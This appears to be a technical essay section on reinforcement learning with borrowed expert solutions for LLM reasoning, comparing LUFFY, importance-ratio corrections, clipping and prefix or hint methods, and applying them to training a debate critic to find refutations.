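The most serious criticism is that software bugs lowered the scores of LUFFY's competitors in the table. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced the low scores for supervised fine-tuning to two bugs. Fine-tuning programs usually split a batch into smaller pieces and add up the gradients before updating the model. In DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, one memory-saving option passed on the gradient of the first piece and silently dropped the rest. The second bug, in OpenRLHF, gave every piece equal weight however many tokens it contained. Fixing both raised the fine-tuned model's average on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0, and most of the gain came from the DeepSpeed fix. LUFFY ran on different software and was not affected.

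Fixing the bugs changed the ranking. On the six mathematics benchmarks, fine-tuning alone averaged 52.2, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0. LUFFY's published score is 50.1, and Limozin and colleagues got 46.3 when they reran it. On the three other benchmarks, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 59.9, ahead of LUFFY's 57.8. Yan and colleagues had reported that LUFFY needed 59% of the computing time of this two-stage method. But when Limozin and colleagues cut the reinforcement learning stage from 500 steps to 50, the two-stage method still averaged 55.6 in mathematics and used about 55% as much computation as LUFFY.

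The difference was wider for Llama. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 14.4 for LUFFY. LUFFY's published scores on the same benchmarks average 15.8, so the low score does not suggest a careless rerun. LUFFY's training rewards stayed nearly flat, whereas Yan and colleagues had seen them rise. The two results may be compatible, since Limozin and colleagues trained on the full set, including problems that took R1 up to 8,192 tokens.

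Their explanation is consistent with the number of successes in each group. After fine-tuning, Llama began reinforcement learning with rewards of about 60%, and Qwen with more than 80%, so most groups already contained several successes, achieved in different ways. In LUFFY's groups, a weak learner contributes seven failures and R1 contributes the only success, so seven of the eight samples teach the learner little except what to avoid.

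The criticism does not undermine LUFFY's claim of a 4.6-point advantage over on-policy training, because the bugs did not affect the on-policy run. Limozin and colleagues did not repeat that comparison. Their single LUFFY run scored 46.3, less than a point above the 45.5 that Yan and colleagues reported for on-policy training. The two scores came from different software, so they give only a rough idea of how much of the advantage would remain if the comparison were repeated.

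The obvious lesson for debate is to fine-tune the critic on borrowed refutations before training it on its own critiques. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters in roughly that order, though the debaters imitated whole speeches instead of selected refutations. But Limozin and colleagues had 46,000 solutions from a strong model to the same problems the learner saw later, whereas fine-tuning before debate can only cover false claims that the proposer already makes or that the trainer can predict.

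Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning looks less attractive when borrowed text is scarce and the problems are very hard. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected problems that their version of Llama-3.1-8B almost never solved in 512 attempts, then sampled until they had one correct solution for each. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised the model's success rate on a single attempt, but its entropy collapsed. After about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved fewer problems within 64 attempts than before. They also tried weighting the solutions and adding them to the update whenever all of the model's attempts had failed, much as a debate trainer might add refutations. This produced noisy gradients and a sudden spike.

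Setlur and colleagues did better by never training on the borrowed tokens. They put the opening of a correct solution into the prompt and trained the model only on its continuation. They also trained on the original problems without openings. On the hard training problems without openings, this method reached three times the final reward of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Openings written by a different model, Qwen3-4B, worked about as well as those written by the model being trained.

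In the prime example, the trainer could start the critic's reply with "choose n so that 41 divides n² + n" and let the critic find 40 or 41. The critic would then win some debates with text it wrote itself, and its update would stay on-policy. The gain depends on whether the critic later thinks of the opening unaided, as the models did in mathematics. If a refutation is a single surprising number, there may be no useful opening that doesn't include the number.

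A trainer could combine these methods by fine-tuning the critic on refutations of common errors, then adding a borrowed refutation, or its opening, only to groups in which every critique of a false claim has failed. Limozin and colleagues note that a mixed stage might improve results further after proper fine-tuning, but that none of the papers on the methods they examined had reported trying it.

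## What importance weighting does to a borrowed refutation

Yan and colleagues first put R1's solutions into the rollout group with fairly conventional weights on the borrowed tokens, and the result was worse than on-policy training. Those weights came from importance weighting, the standard statistical correction for learning from samples from a different distribution. The correction is sound, but it cancels most of the benefit of borrowing a refutation that the critic almost never writes.

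### The importance ratio

The policy gradient averages A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the responses that the learner itself would write. Suppose the responses come instead from a source model that writes y with probability μ(y | x). A plain average would then count each response as often as the source writes it. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ corrects the count:

Σ π(y | x) · A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ μ(y | x) · [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] · A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

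Both sums run over every possible response y. The left side is the on-policy gradient, and the right side is an average over the source's responses. The term in square brackets is the importance ratio. It gives a weight of one half to a response that the source writes twice as often as the learner does.

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the condition for this equation: the source must assign some probability to every response the learner could write. If the source never writes a response, that response drops out of the right-hand sum, and reweighting can't restore it. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so the condition usually holds in theory. It fails if the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, or if the source is a single stored text. *ExGRPO* (2025), a method that replays the learner's own past successes,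 reverses the condition, requiring the learner to assign some probability to every response the older policy could write. That keeps the ratio above zero, but it doesn't make the two sides of the equation equal.

Suppose the critic that refutes the prime claim once in 10,000 critiques is trained on critiques from a source that refutes it half the time. The importance ratio of the refutation is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 critiques of its own, the critic would write the refutation about once, adding A to the total update. In 10,000 critiques from the source, the refutation appears about 5,000 times and adds 0.0002 · A each time, which also totals A.

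Borrowing with exact weights makes the update steadier. The refutation's average contribution per critique stays at only 0.0001 · A, but its standard deviation falls from about 0.01 · A to 0.0001 · A.

### Whole texts and single tokens

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose a critique has 200 tokens, and the learner gives each of them 0.9 times the probability that the source gave it. The two models agree closely on every token, but the product is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each ratio were 1.1, the product would be about 190 million. The ratios average 1 across everything the source could write, but in a real batch nearly every critique gets almost no weight, and an occasional one outweighs all the others combined.

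Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the token ratios are independent, the variance of their product grows exponentially with the number of tokens, T. The variance is (1 + δ)ᵀ − 1, where δ measures how much the two models' predictions differ at a typical token. For 200 tokens, the variance is 6.3 when δ is 0.01 and about 190 million when δ is 0.1.

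GRPO avoids the product by weighting each token with its own ratio:

rₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / μ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here y₍<t₎ is the text before token t. This ratio corrects for how often each model writes the next token given that text, but not for how often each model writes the text itself. In the prime example, once the source has written "n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 ×", both models assign "41" a probability close to 1. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the critic trains on that token at full weight, although on its own it would write the preceding text in only about one in 10,000 critiques.

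*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) gives a limit on the resulting error. Let J be the learner's expected reward and L the quantity whose gradient the per-token ratios estimate. Then

|J − L| ≤ 2 · A_max · (Σ εₜ)²

where A_max is the largest possible advantage and εₜ is the largest difference between the two models' predictions at position t, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 tokens, advantages of at most 1 and a difference of 0.001 at each position, the error is at most 0.08. With a difference of 0.05, the limit is 200, which is no information at all about a reward between 0 and 1. The bound is useful when the source is a slightly older copy of the learner. Two different models can disagree almost completely about the next token in some contexts, and there it guarantees nothing.

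### How long the critic takes to learn the refutation

A toy example shows how the small push affects training time. The critic chooses between a refutation, which earns a reward of 1, and a quibble, which earns 0. The refutation has logit z and the quibble's logit is fixed at 0, so the softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities) gives the refutation the probability p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ).

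The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent therefore raises z at the rate p(1 − p), which is only about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001. Starting from p₀, the time needed to reach p = ½ is

T = (1 − p₀)/p₀ + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) − p₀/(1 − p₀)

For small p₀, this time is roughly 1/p₀, where time means the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Starting from p₀ = 0.0001, the critic needs about 10,017 units, whether it samples refutations itself or learns from another source's refutations with exact importance weights, because the expected gradient is the same.

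Supervised fine-tuning maximises log p instead of p. The slope of log p is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the refutation is rare. The time becomes

T = 1 + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) − p₀/(1 − p₀)

This grows only like ln(1/p₀), and from 0.0001 it comes to about 10.2 units.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a gap of the same kind for linear models with a small learning rate and inputs that don't interfere with one another. It also tests whether better sampling would close the gap, using three small classification tasks with so few possible labels that the exact gradient could be computed without sampling. When pretraining had made an example's correct label very unlikely, training on rewards still failed to learn it in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned it quickly.

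The same work trained T5-base, a small and now old language model, to answer questions about stories. Reward training alone reached an average test reward of 0.12, while supervised training followed by reward training reached 0.54. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus did not help. This supports the argument for fine-tuning the critic first, at least where the trainer has refutations to fine-tune on.

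A trainer might try to match the speed of supervised training by giving more weight to rare successes in the learner's own samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that GRPO already does some of this. When groups are very large, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the gradient on hard problems by about 1/√p, where p is the learner's success rate. In a group of eight with one success, the division only raises that success's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. The paper's own method, MaxRL, goes further by dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of samples, which approximates the 1/p weight of a likelihood loss. But *RL2ML* (2026) points out that the MaxRL update is zero when a group contains no success. A borrowed refutation can supply the missing success, but the trainer still has to decide how much weight to give it.

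### What the toy example leaves out

Borrowing can help much more when the refutation's low probability is spread over many tokens, as it can be in real critiques. Suppose its probability of 0.0001 comes from four unlikely tokens with a probability of 0.1 each. On-policy, the expected push on each token depends on the critic producing all four, and raising each probability to ½ takes about 3,300 units of time. If the text comes from a source that gives each token a probability near 1, and the trainer uses per-token ratios, each token gets a push of p(1 − p) with p = 0.1, and the time falls to about 13 units. The source has already written the earlier tokens, so the critic can learn each token without having to produce the others. Borrowing helps here because the per-token ratio is biased. That bias doesn't help if the refutation depends on a single token with a probability of 0.0001.

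A critic also has more than two options, which can make matters worse. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, which here can stand for a refutation, a quibble that usually persuades the judge and a hopeless complaint. The gradient on each logit is the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the probabilities start at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the gradient is 0.038 for the quibble and 0.009 for the refutation, so the quibble can become the critic's most likely choice long before the refutation catches up. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the refutation has the larger gradient and training converges quickly.

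Long chains of decisions can be even harder. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs problems in which the best action's logit falls for a long time before it rises, even though the learner follows the exact gradient.

The toy critic, however, cannot benefit from practice on other claims, as a real critic might. The choice of optimizer matters less than one might expect, because Adam, the usual one, rescales the gradient for the whole batch, so a claim with a tiny gradient still contributes very little compared with the others.

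### LUFFY's weights

In LUFFY, the ratio for a borrowed token should be the learner's probability divided by R1's, but *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* sets R1's probability to 1 for every token, so the ratio is the learner's probability p. This saves computation and lets a trainer use text from any source. In 2026, *MOER* still describes it as standard practice.

LUFFY replaces R1's probability for each token with 1, which can only lower the ratio. If R1 gave a token 0.5 and the learner gives it 0.4, the correct ratio is 0.8 and LUFFY's is 0.4. The replacement also treats R1 as a source that can write only the stored solution, and such a source doesn't cover anything else the learner might write. The borrowed part of the objective becomes the sum of the learner's probabilities for the stored tokens, multiplied by the advantage, so training rewards the learner for copying the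 solution and no longer uses it to estimate the on-policy gradient.

With these weights, the push on a borrowed token's logit is p(1 − p) times the advantage, as in the toy example. It is strongest for tokens to which the learner already gives a probability of about ½, and almost zero for those it gives very low probability. Yan and colleagues found that the model's entropy collapsed much faster than in on-policy training, because training reinforced the parts of R1's solutions that were already likely under the model and had little effect on the rest. Scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off and ended close to those of on-policy training.

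Their remedy, which they call policy shaping, replaces the ratio x in the objective with

f(x) = x / (x + 0.1)

Shaping multiplies the gradient by the slope of f, which is 0.1 / (x + 0.1)². The slope is 10 at x = 0, so shaping speeds up learning by at most a factor of ten. The slope falls to 1 at about x = 0.22, and above that shaping slows learning. For a token with a probability of 0.9, shaping cuts the gradient to a tenth. The table gives the time to reach a probability of ½ in the toy example.

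| Starting probability | Plain ratio | LUFFY's shaping | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 16 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 127 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 1,032 | 10.2 |

Shaping speeds up the rarest tokens the most, by nearly ten times at a starting probability of 0.0001, but the time they take still grows in proportion to 1/p₀. A constant smaller than 0.1 would speed them up further. With 0.01, the time from 0.0001 falls to about 221 units. Yan and colleagues tried five values between 0.05 and 0.5 and found that 0.1 worked best. But they seem to have compared them on the same benchmarks used for their main results, so 0.1 may be tuned to those benchmarks.

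With shaping, entropy stayed higher than in the on-policy run, where it fell to nearly zero after about 200 steps. Entropy in the shaped run sometimes rose, which Yan and colleagues interpreted as continued exploration. In Bi and colleagues' LUFFY runs, however, rising entropy coincided with worse results. Higher entropy may mean that the learner is still trying new arguments, or only that the borrowed text has made its predictions less certain.

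### Two kinds of clipping

GRPO's clip limits r to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, multiplies it by A, and uses the smaller of that product and the unclipped r · A. With this range, the clip stops the update once r exceeds 1.2 for a winning response or drops below 0.8 for a losing one.

LUFFY drops the clip for borrowed tokens because, when R1's probability is 1, the clip would affect winning and losing solutions unequally. The ratio can then never exceed 1, so the clip would never limit updates on a winning solution, but it would block updates on a losing solution's tokens wherever the learner's probability is below 0.8. This makes no difference in mathematics, where every borrowed solution is correct and its advantage is never negative. In debate, however, a judge may reject a sound refutation. Restoring the clip would keep the learner from unlearning most of that refutation's tokens, but it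 would also protect bad refutations.

Removing a different clip, the one applied to the learner's own tokens, raised LUFFY's benchmark average. The formula for the shaped objective still includes that clip, and only an appendix explains its removal. The clip had taken effect more often than in on-policy training, and Yan and colleagues thought it was holding back learning from R1's solutions. Removing it also caused the instability that *MOER* found.

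Clipping can also directly prevent learning from borrowed text. *Reason in the Words You Speak* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about videos, reports that clipping in mixed groups suppresses updates on the tokens most important to the teacher's reasoning. The learner probably assigns these tokens low probability, and in debate the decisive "40" would be one of them.

### Does the convergence theorem apply?

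Yan and colleagues offer a theorem in support of their method. It assumes that the objective J is smooth, with a constant L limiting how fast its gradient changes, that no single gradient is larger than σ, and that every importance weight lies between w_min and w_max. If the learning rate shrinks suitably with the number of updates K, then at some point during training the expected squared gradient is at most

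σ · √( 2 (J* − J₀) · L · w_max / (K · w_min) )

where J₀ is the starting value of the objective and J* its best value. The bound shrinks like 1/√K.

The theorem does not cover LUFFY's actual training. It applies to the objective before shaping, and it requires clipped weights, whereas LUFFY leaves the borrowed weights unclipped. When R1's probability is set to 1, these weights cannot exceed 1, but they can approach 0. If the smallest weight is 0.0001, the bound is 100 times looser than with equal weights, and reaching the same bound takes 10,000 times as many updates.

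The proof has a gap even when the weights are bounded, because it assumes that the weighted gradient points, on average, in the same direction as the true gradient. This can fail when the weights depend on the samples. Suppose two samples have gradients of +3 and −1, which average +1. With weights of 0.1 and 1, the weighted average is −0.35, so the update moves in the wrong direction. Exact importance weights avoid this because they correct for how often the source writes each sample, but replacing R1's probabilities with 1 removes that guarantee.

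We would also learn little about exploration from a valid theorem. It would guarantee a point where the gradient is small, and a critic that almost never refutes is already at such a point. In the toy example, a critic with p = 0.0001 has a squared gradient of about 10⁻⁸ before training starts.

Yan and colleagues also argue that shaping reduces the variance of the weights. They approximate f by a straight line around a ratio of 1, and under this approximation the variance falls to less than 1% of its original value. The approximation assumes that the ratios average 1, as they would with R1's real probabilities. With LUFFY's substitution, all the ratios are below 1 and many are close to 0, where f is steep and magnifies the differences between weights up to tenfold. The case for LUFFY's weights therefore depends on its experimental results.

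### Other corrections

Researchers have proposed many other ways to handle the ratio, mostly for text from a slightly outdated copy of the learner. These methods behave very differently on a borrowed refutation. Suppose a winning critique has 200 tokens, and the decisive "40" has a probability of 0.0001 under the learner and 0.5 under the source. Both models give each of the other 199 tokens a probability of 0.9. The table shows how much weight the gradient gives to "40" and to the tokens after it.

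| Correction | Weight on "40" | Weight on later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text ratio | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Product of ratios up to each token | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Per-token ratio | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Per-token, capped at 2 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Per-token, set to 0 outside 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Per-token, forced into 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of all token ratios | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LUFFY | 0.001 | 0.09 |
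| Learner's own earlier probability as denominator | 1 | 1 |

Truncation caps large ratios so that a few samples don't dominate the update. It has no effect here because the refutation's ratio is too small. Discarding extreme ratios removes the decisive token from the update. Raising the weight itself to 0.8 strongly reinforces "40", but GRPO's standard clip leaves a small ratio unchanged when the response wins.

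Zhang and colleagues recommend weighting each token by the product of the ratios up to that token. Unlike the per-token ratio, this product corrects for the earlier text, and it varies less than the whole-text ratio because it leaves out later tokens. They also widen the clipping range for later tokens, since the product drifts further from 1 as the text gets longer. On competition mathematics with a Python interpreter, their method had a better average than GRPO and GSPO for Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. For the borrowed refutation, however, the more accurate correction makes things worse, because the product is 0.0002 once the critique reaches "40" and everything after that gets almost no weight.

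GSPO uses the geometric mean. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) defends ratios for whole responses on the grounds that every token in a response shares one advantage, but still recommends clipping to control their variance. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds a practical reason. In models that send each token through only some of their parts, small routing changes make token ratios jump and trigger the clip. The geometric mean smooths out these jumps, and it would also smooth out the surprise of "40", so the critic would learn that token at almost full weight. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the mean is no longer a correct importance ratio.

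*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) departs furthest from exact weighting. It puts one expert solution into a group, divides the learner's current probability by its probability before the update, and sets the remaining correction for the expert to 1. The ratio therefore starts at 1 however unlikely the text is. The update resembles that of a likelihood loss, multiplied by an advantage that shrinks as the learner improves. Even if clipping limited the rise in the probability of the token "40" to 20% per batch, that probability could go from 0.0001 to ½ in about 47 batches. The method uses only a handful of expert solutions and then continues with on-policy groups. It did better than fine-tuning on the same solutions.

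Using the correct denominator, where it is available, brings back the original problem. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) gives the learner a hint after all its attempts have failed, then divides the successful solution's probability without the hint by its probability with the hint. If a hint made the critic write "40" half the time, the ratio would again be 0.0002. The method then applies LUFFY-style shaping to the ratio, which restores part of the push. *ExGRPO* does the same for the learner's older solutions, where the ratios are usually much closer to 1.

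With exact importance ratios, adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged, so the trainer can subtract any baseline that does not depend on the response. Han and Hu show that this no longer holds once the trainer caps or clips the ratios. Subtracting the group's mean fixes this for whole-text ratios but leaves some bias with per-token ratios. They remove this bias by subtracting, at each position, the average weighted gradient over every possible next token. That requires the source model's probability for every token in its vocabulary, which a trainer is unlikely to get from a commercial model.

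Their analysis assumes that all the responses in a group come from the same model, which is not true of a mixed group. But the borrowed critique's reward does not depend on what the critic wrote, so including it in the mean does not bias the update from the critic's own seven critiques, apart from scaling it by a constant 7/8. At the first update after sampling, the choice of weights can bias only the update from the borrowed text.

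## How borrowed refutations mismatch the learner, and how to reduce it

Weights control how strongly a critic learns from a borrowed refutation, but they don't change the refutation's text, so the critic may still copy an argument that it doesn't understand or couldn't defend. The cause is distribution mismatch, which means that the texts and debate positions in the borrowed data differ from those the critic produces. They can differ in wording, reasoning, the stage of the debate or the claim under attack.

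### Four mismatches

Mismatches in wording and length are the easiest to see. Suppose the critic usually writes three sentences, while the source writes a page with numbered headings before giving the counterexample n = 40. Every token of a winning critique gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces the headings along with the counterexample. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observed this in mathematics in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*. When they trained a learner on 80% of the tokens in openings taken from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, it soon copied the length of R1's answers instead of getting better at the problems.

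A refutation can also rest on knowledge or inference steps that the learner lacks. Suppose the claim is that n² + n + 41 is always prime. A strong source may use n² + n = n(n + 1) to work out that n = 40 gives 40 · 41 + 41 = 41 · 41, but write only "take n = 40". A critic that can't do this factorisation can learn to write 40 here, but that wouldn't lead it to try n = 16 on n² + n + 17.

Training a small model on solutions that are too hard for it can even make it worse. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions from much larger models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on the MATH benchmark fell from 49.4% to 42.6% with Gemini's solutions and to 40.8% with R1's longer ones. The three-billion-parameter version hardly changed on MATH but lost at least eight points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The solutions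 were long and unfamiliar in style as well as hard to follow, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from missing steps.

In a debate, the critic may also end up in a position it almost never reaches by itself. Suppose it learns to write "n = 40 gives 1681, which is not prime", and the proposer replies that 1681 must be prime because 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 don't divide it. The critic has to answer that 1681 = 41 · 41, but it has almost no practice doing this because it almost never raised n = 40 in its own debates. If it concedes or gives a wrong factor, it loses even though its refutation was sound. Ending the debate with the proposer's rebuttal avoids this problem but leaves the rebuttal unanswered.

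Finally, a stored refutation no longer applies once the proposer stops making the claim it refutes. After losing often enough, the proposer may claim only that n² + n + 41 is prime for n from 0 to 39, which is true. The stored critique, which uses n = 40, then refutes a claim the proposer didn't make. A careful judge will reject it, but if the judge accepts it, the critic is rewarded for misreading the proposal.

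### Compounding error

Imitation learning has a standard bound on how much small differences from an expert can cost. Suppose a critic has learned to continue the source's critiques. As long as everything so far could have come from the source, the critic picks a wrong next token with probability ε. After one such slip, it is continuing a text unlike any in its training data, and in the worst case every later token is wrong as well. In a critique of T tokens, a slip at token t spoils T − t + 1 of them, so the expected number of wrong tokens is at most

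ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ ε · T²

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this form, with a T² term. If ε is 0.001 and the critique has 200 tokens, the critic makes 0.2 mistakes on average when it predicts each next token of the source's text. If it writes the whole critique itself and never recovers from a mistake, it gets about 19 tokens wrong on average. For a 400-token critique, the average is about 70, nearly four times as many.

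The worst case is too pessimistic for debate. A critic can notice a slip and correct it. The verdict is also a single reward, so slips can lower the critic's expected reward by no more than the probability of making at least one, which is at most εT, or 0.2 for the shorter critique. But T covers everything the critic writes in a debate, including its answers to challenges.

The classic remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert states what it would have done at each position the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those answers. If one slip never adds more than u to the total loss, the bound falls to roughly u · ε · T, which grows in proportion to the length T. The methods below apply the same idea to different degrees, by letting the learner write more of the text or by having the source respond to what the learner wrote.

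### Giving the critic a hint

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) observe that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at what it can already do. When they trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, most of the newly solved problems were ones the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts before training. Their method, Guide, is meant to expand the range of problems a model can solve, without showing it a solution.

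Guide needs a hint for each problem. GPT-4o wrote the hints from a human-written solution, with instructions to suggest a direction and not reveal the path. The learner first makes several attempts without the hint. If all of them fail, it makes the same number again with the hint in its prompt, and both sets enter one group. For each token of a hinted attempt, the importance ratio is

(learner's current probability without the hint) / (learner's earlier probability with the hint)

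The update therefore trains the learner to write the solution when nobody gives it the hint.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, Guide raised the average of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to 51.0%, compared with 49.3% for GRPO and 40.4% for fine-tuning on the human solutions. When the model was allowed longer answers, Guide's advantage over GRPO almost vanished at that size (49.6% against 49.3%), but it was 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. The timing of the hints had a larger effect. When Nath and colleagues gave the hint on every problem, the average fell to 41.0%, far below training with no hints.

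Training also became unstable when they put the learner's probability without the hint in the ratio's denominator, although a similar choice worked for the few expert solutions in *Can David Beat Goliath?*. It also diverged after about 50 steps unless they removed the clip. They attribute this to the clip inflating small ratios, but the standard clip doesn't change a small ratio when the response wins, so the cause is unclear.

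For a critic, the source could read the proposal and write a hint such as "look for an n that makes every term a multiple of the same number". The critic would find n = 41 and write the explanation and private reasoning itself. Borrowed refutations often lack such reasoning. The trainer would have to discard reasoning that mentions the hint, or the critic would learn to refer to advice it never received. The source also has a harder job than GPT-4o had, because nobody has a worked solution for a proposal that has just been written.

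Guide shortens the search for a winning critique more than it speeds up the learning. A theorem in the same work gives the expected gain in reward from one small update on an unsolved problem as

η · [ A · p² + (1 − p)ᵏ · Ã · p ]

where η is the learning rate, p the chance of success without the hint, k the number of attempts, and A and Ã the advantages of unhinted and hinted successes. The first term is plain GRPO's and the second is what the hints add. With p = 0.0001, k = 8 and both advantages set to 1, the terms are 0.00000001 and about 0.0001. The hint multiplies the gain by 10,000, yet the gain is still tiny, for the same reason that exact weights made borrowing slow. Guide's training code also reshapes the ratios, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

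### Giving the critic an opening

Prefix methods supply the first part of an expert answer and let the learner finish it. Suppose a refutation takes four steps and the learner gets each one right with probability 0.1. Alone, the learner succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. With the first two steps supplied, it succeeds once in 100 attempts, and with the first three, once in ten.

BREAD looks for the right amount of help by trial. It takes a question and a complete expert solution, and works as follows.

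1. The learner writes eight solutions. If any of them is correct, the update is ordinary GRPO.
2. If all eight fail, the program cuts the expert solution into ten pieces and puts the first half in the prompt.
3. The learner writes eight continuations. If all are correct, the program shortens the opening, and if all are wrong, it lengthens it.
4. Once some continuations succeed and others fail, the program computes the GRPO update from them.

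The opening is part of the prompt, so only the learner's own words receive a gradient. As the learner improves, it needs shorter openings, so it practises earlier steps.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of competition problems. BREAD reached 64.7%, against 47.5% for GRPO and 53.7% for fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Adding the complete expert solution to each group helped less than BREAD, and the researchers suspect that the small model could not imitate the large one's reasoning. On the easier MATH problems, fine-tuning followed by GRPO did as well as BREAD (84.6% and 84.3%). The methods differed most clearly on 500 problems that a fine-tuned model had failed three times each. Training on 400 of these noticeably improved results on the other 100 only with BREAD.

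The BREAD paper explains the advantage with a model in which the learner can move only one place left or right along a line of K places, while the expert reaches the end in T long jumps. The learner therefore can't copy the expert's jumps. Starting at random, it needs a text length of about K² to reach the end and earn a reward. If it starts from the expert's last stop before the end and works backwards stop by stop, it needs only about K²/T. The proof covers a version of BREAD that memorises successful continuations, which is simpler than training a network, but the line model fits a critic that can follow an argument in small steps but not large ones.

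Huang and colleagues instead train on both the opening and the continuation. In their method, Prefix-RFT, one response in each group begins with part of an R1 solution, and the learner writes the rest. The advantage of the finished response applies to both parts. The ratio for the opening uses the learner's earlier probability as its denominator, so even improbable tokens start at full weight. To stop these tokens from dominating the update, the method trains on only the 20% of opening tokens where the learner's predictions have the highest entropy. The openings tend to be long at first and vary more in length later.

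With the same model and data as the LUFFY experiments, Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8% on their six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for LUFFY and 45.5% for on-policy training. Huang and colleagues also report that Prefix-RFT beats fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but software bugs had lowered the score they used for that method. After fixing the bugs, Limozin and colleagues obtained a score well above that of Prefix-RFT.

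There is some evidence that the openings taught the model new solutions. With 2,048 attempts per problem, the model trained on-policy solved about as many AIME problems as the untrained model, while the one trained with Prefix-RFT solved two more of the 30 problems (6.67 percentage points) on both the 2024 and 2025 exams. The source of the openings didn't have to be strong. A learner with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 39.8% with openings from a distilled R1 model of the same size, and 40.6% with openings from a 32-billion-parameter one.

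Researchers disagree about whether to train on the opening. When Huang and colleagues used it only as a prompt in Prefix-RFT, their scores fell to the level of on-policy training, but BREAD and Setlur and colleagues' method both benefit from openings they never train on. This may be because the methods use openings differently within a group of responses. Prefix-RFT gives an opening of random length to one response in the group, while BREAD starts all eight responses from an opening chosen to produce both successes and failures.

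Making that choice would require a debate trainer to run extra debates. With ten pieces, the search can take four rounds, each with eight critiques, eight rebuttals and, if the judge votes eight times per debate, 64 votes. Finding one usable opening can therefore take up to 256 votes. Prefix-RFT adds no debates, but its entropy filter could miss the decisive token. The update includes "40" if the critic spreads its probability over several values of n, because its entropy before that token is then high. But if the critic puts nearly all its probability on n = 10, its entropy is low and the filter drops "40", even though this is the case where the critic most needs correcting.

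### Repairing the critic's own attempt

A failed critique may be mostly right. Suppose the critic writes "n = 40 gives 40 · 41 + 41 = 1681, which is prime". Only the last three words are wrong, but an ordinary update treats the whole critique as a failure. *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SCOPE that keeps the steps before the first error. The source model rewrites everything from that error onwards, because later steps may depend on it.

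SCOPE needs a process reward model, a separate model that estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct. From the failed solutions in a group, SCOPE picks one of typical length that has many steps before its first error. It keeps the steps before the first one that scores below 0.5, and DeepSeek-R1 finishes the solution. SCOPE does this only if at least two attempts have failed, because repairing a single failure would make all eight solutions in the group correct and leave no differences to learn from.

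The update applies the usual clipped ratio to the learner's own steps. For R1's tokens, it uses a likelihood term multiplied by the advantage and by p / (p + 1), where p is the learner's probability for the token. That factor is almost equal to p when p is small, so a repair token with a probability of 0.0001 would get a weight of about 0.0001. SCOPE is therefore suited to corrections that are fairly likely under the learner.

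With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCOPE averaged 46.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.4% for LUFFY, which replaces the whole solution, and 39.2% for on-policy training. LUFFY also uses a different objective, so keeping the learner's steps may not account for the whole gap between the two. With a weaker source, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, SCOPE still averaged 44.6%. Ren and colleagues conclude that closeness to the learner matters more than the strength of the source. Their results are less decisive, since staying closer to the learner gained 1.2 points over LUFFY with the weaker source, and switching to the stronger source added another 2.0.

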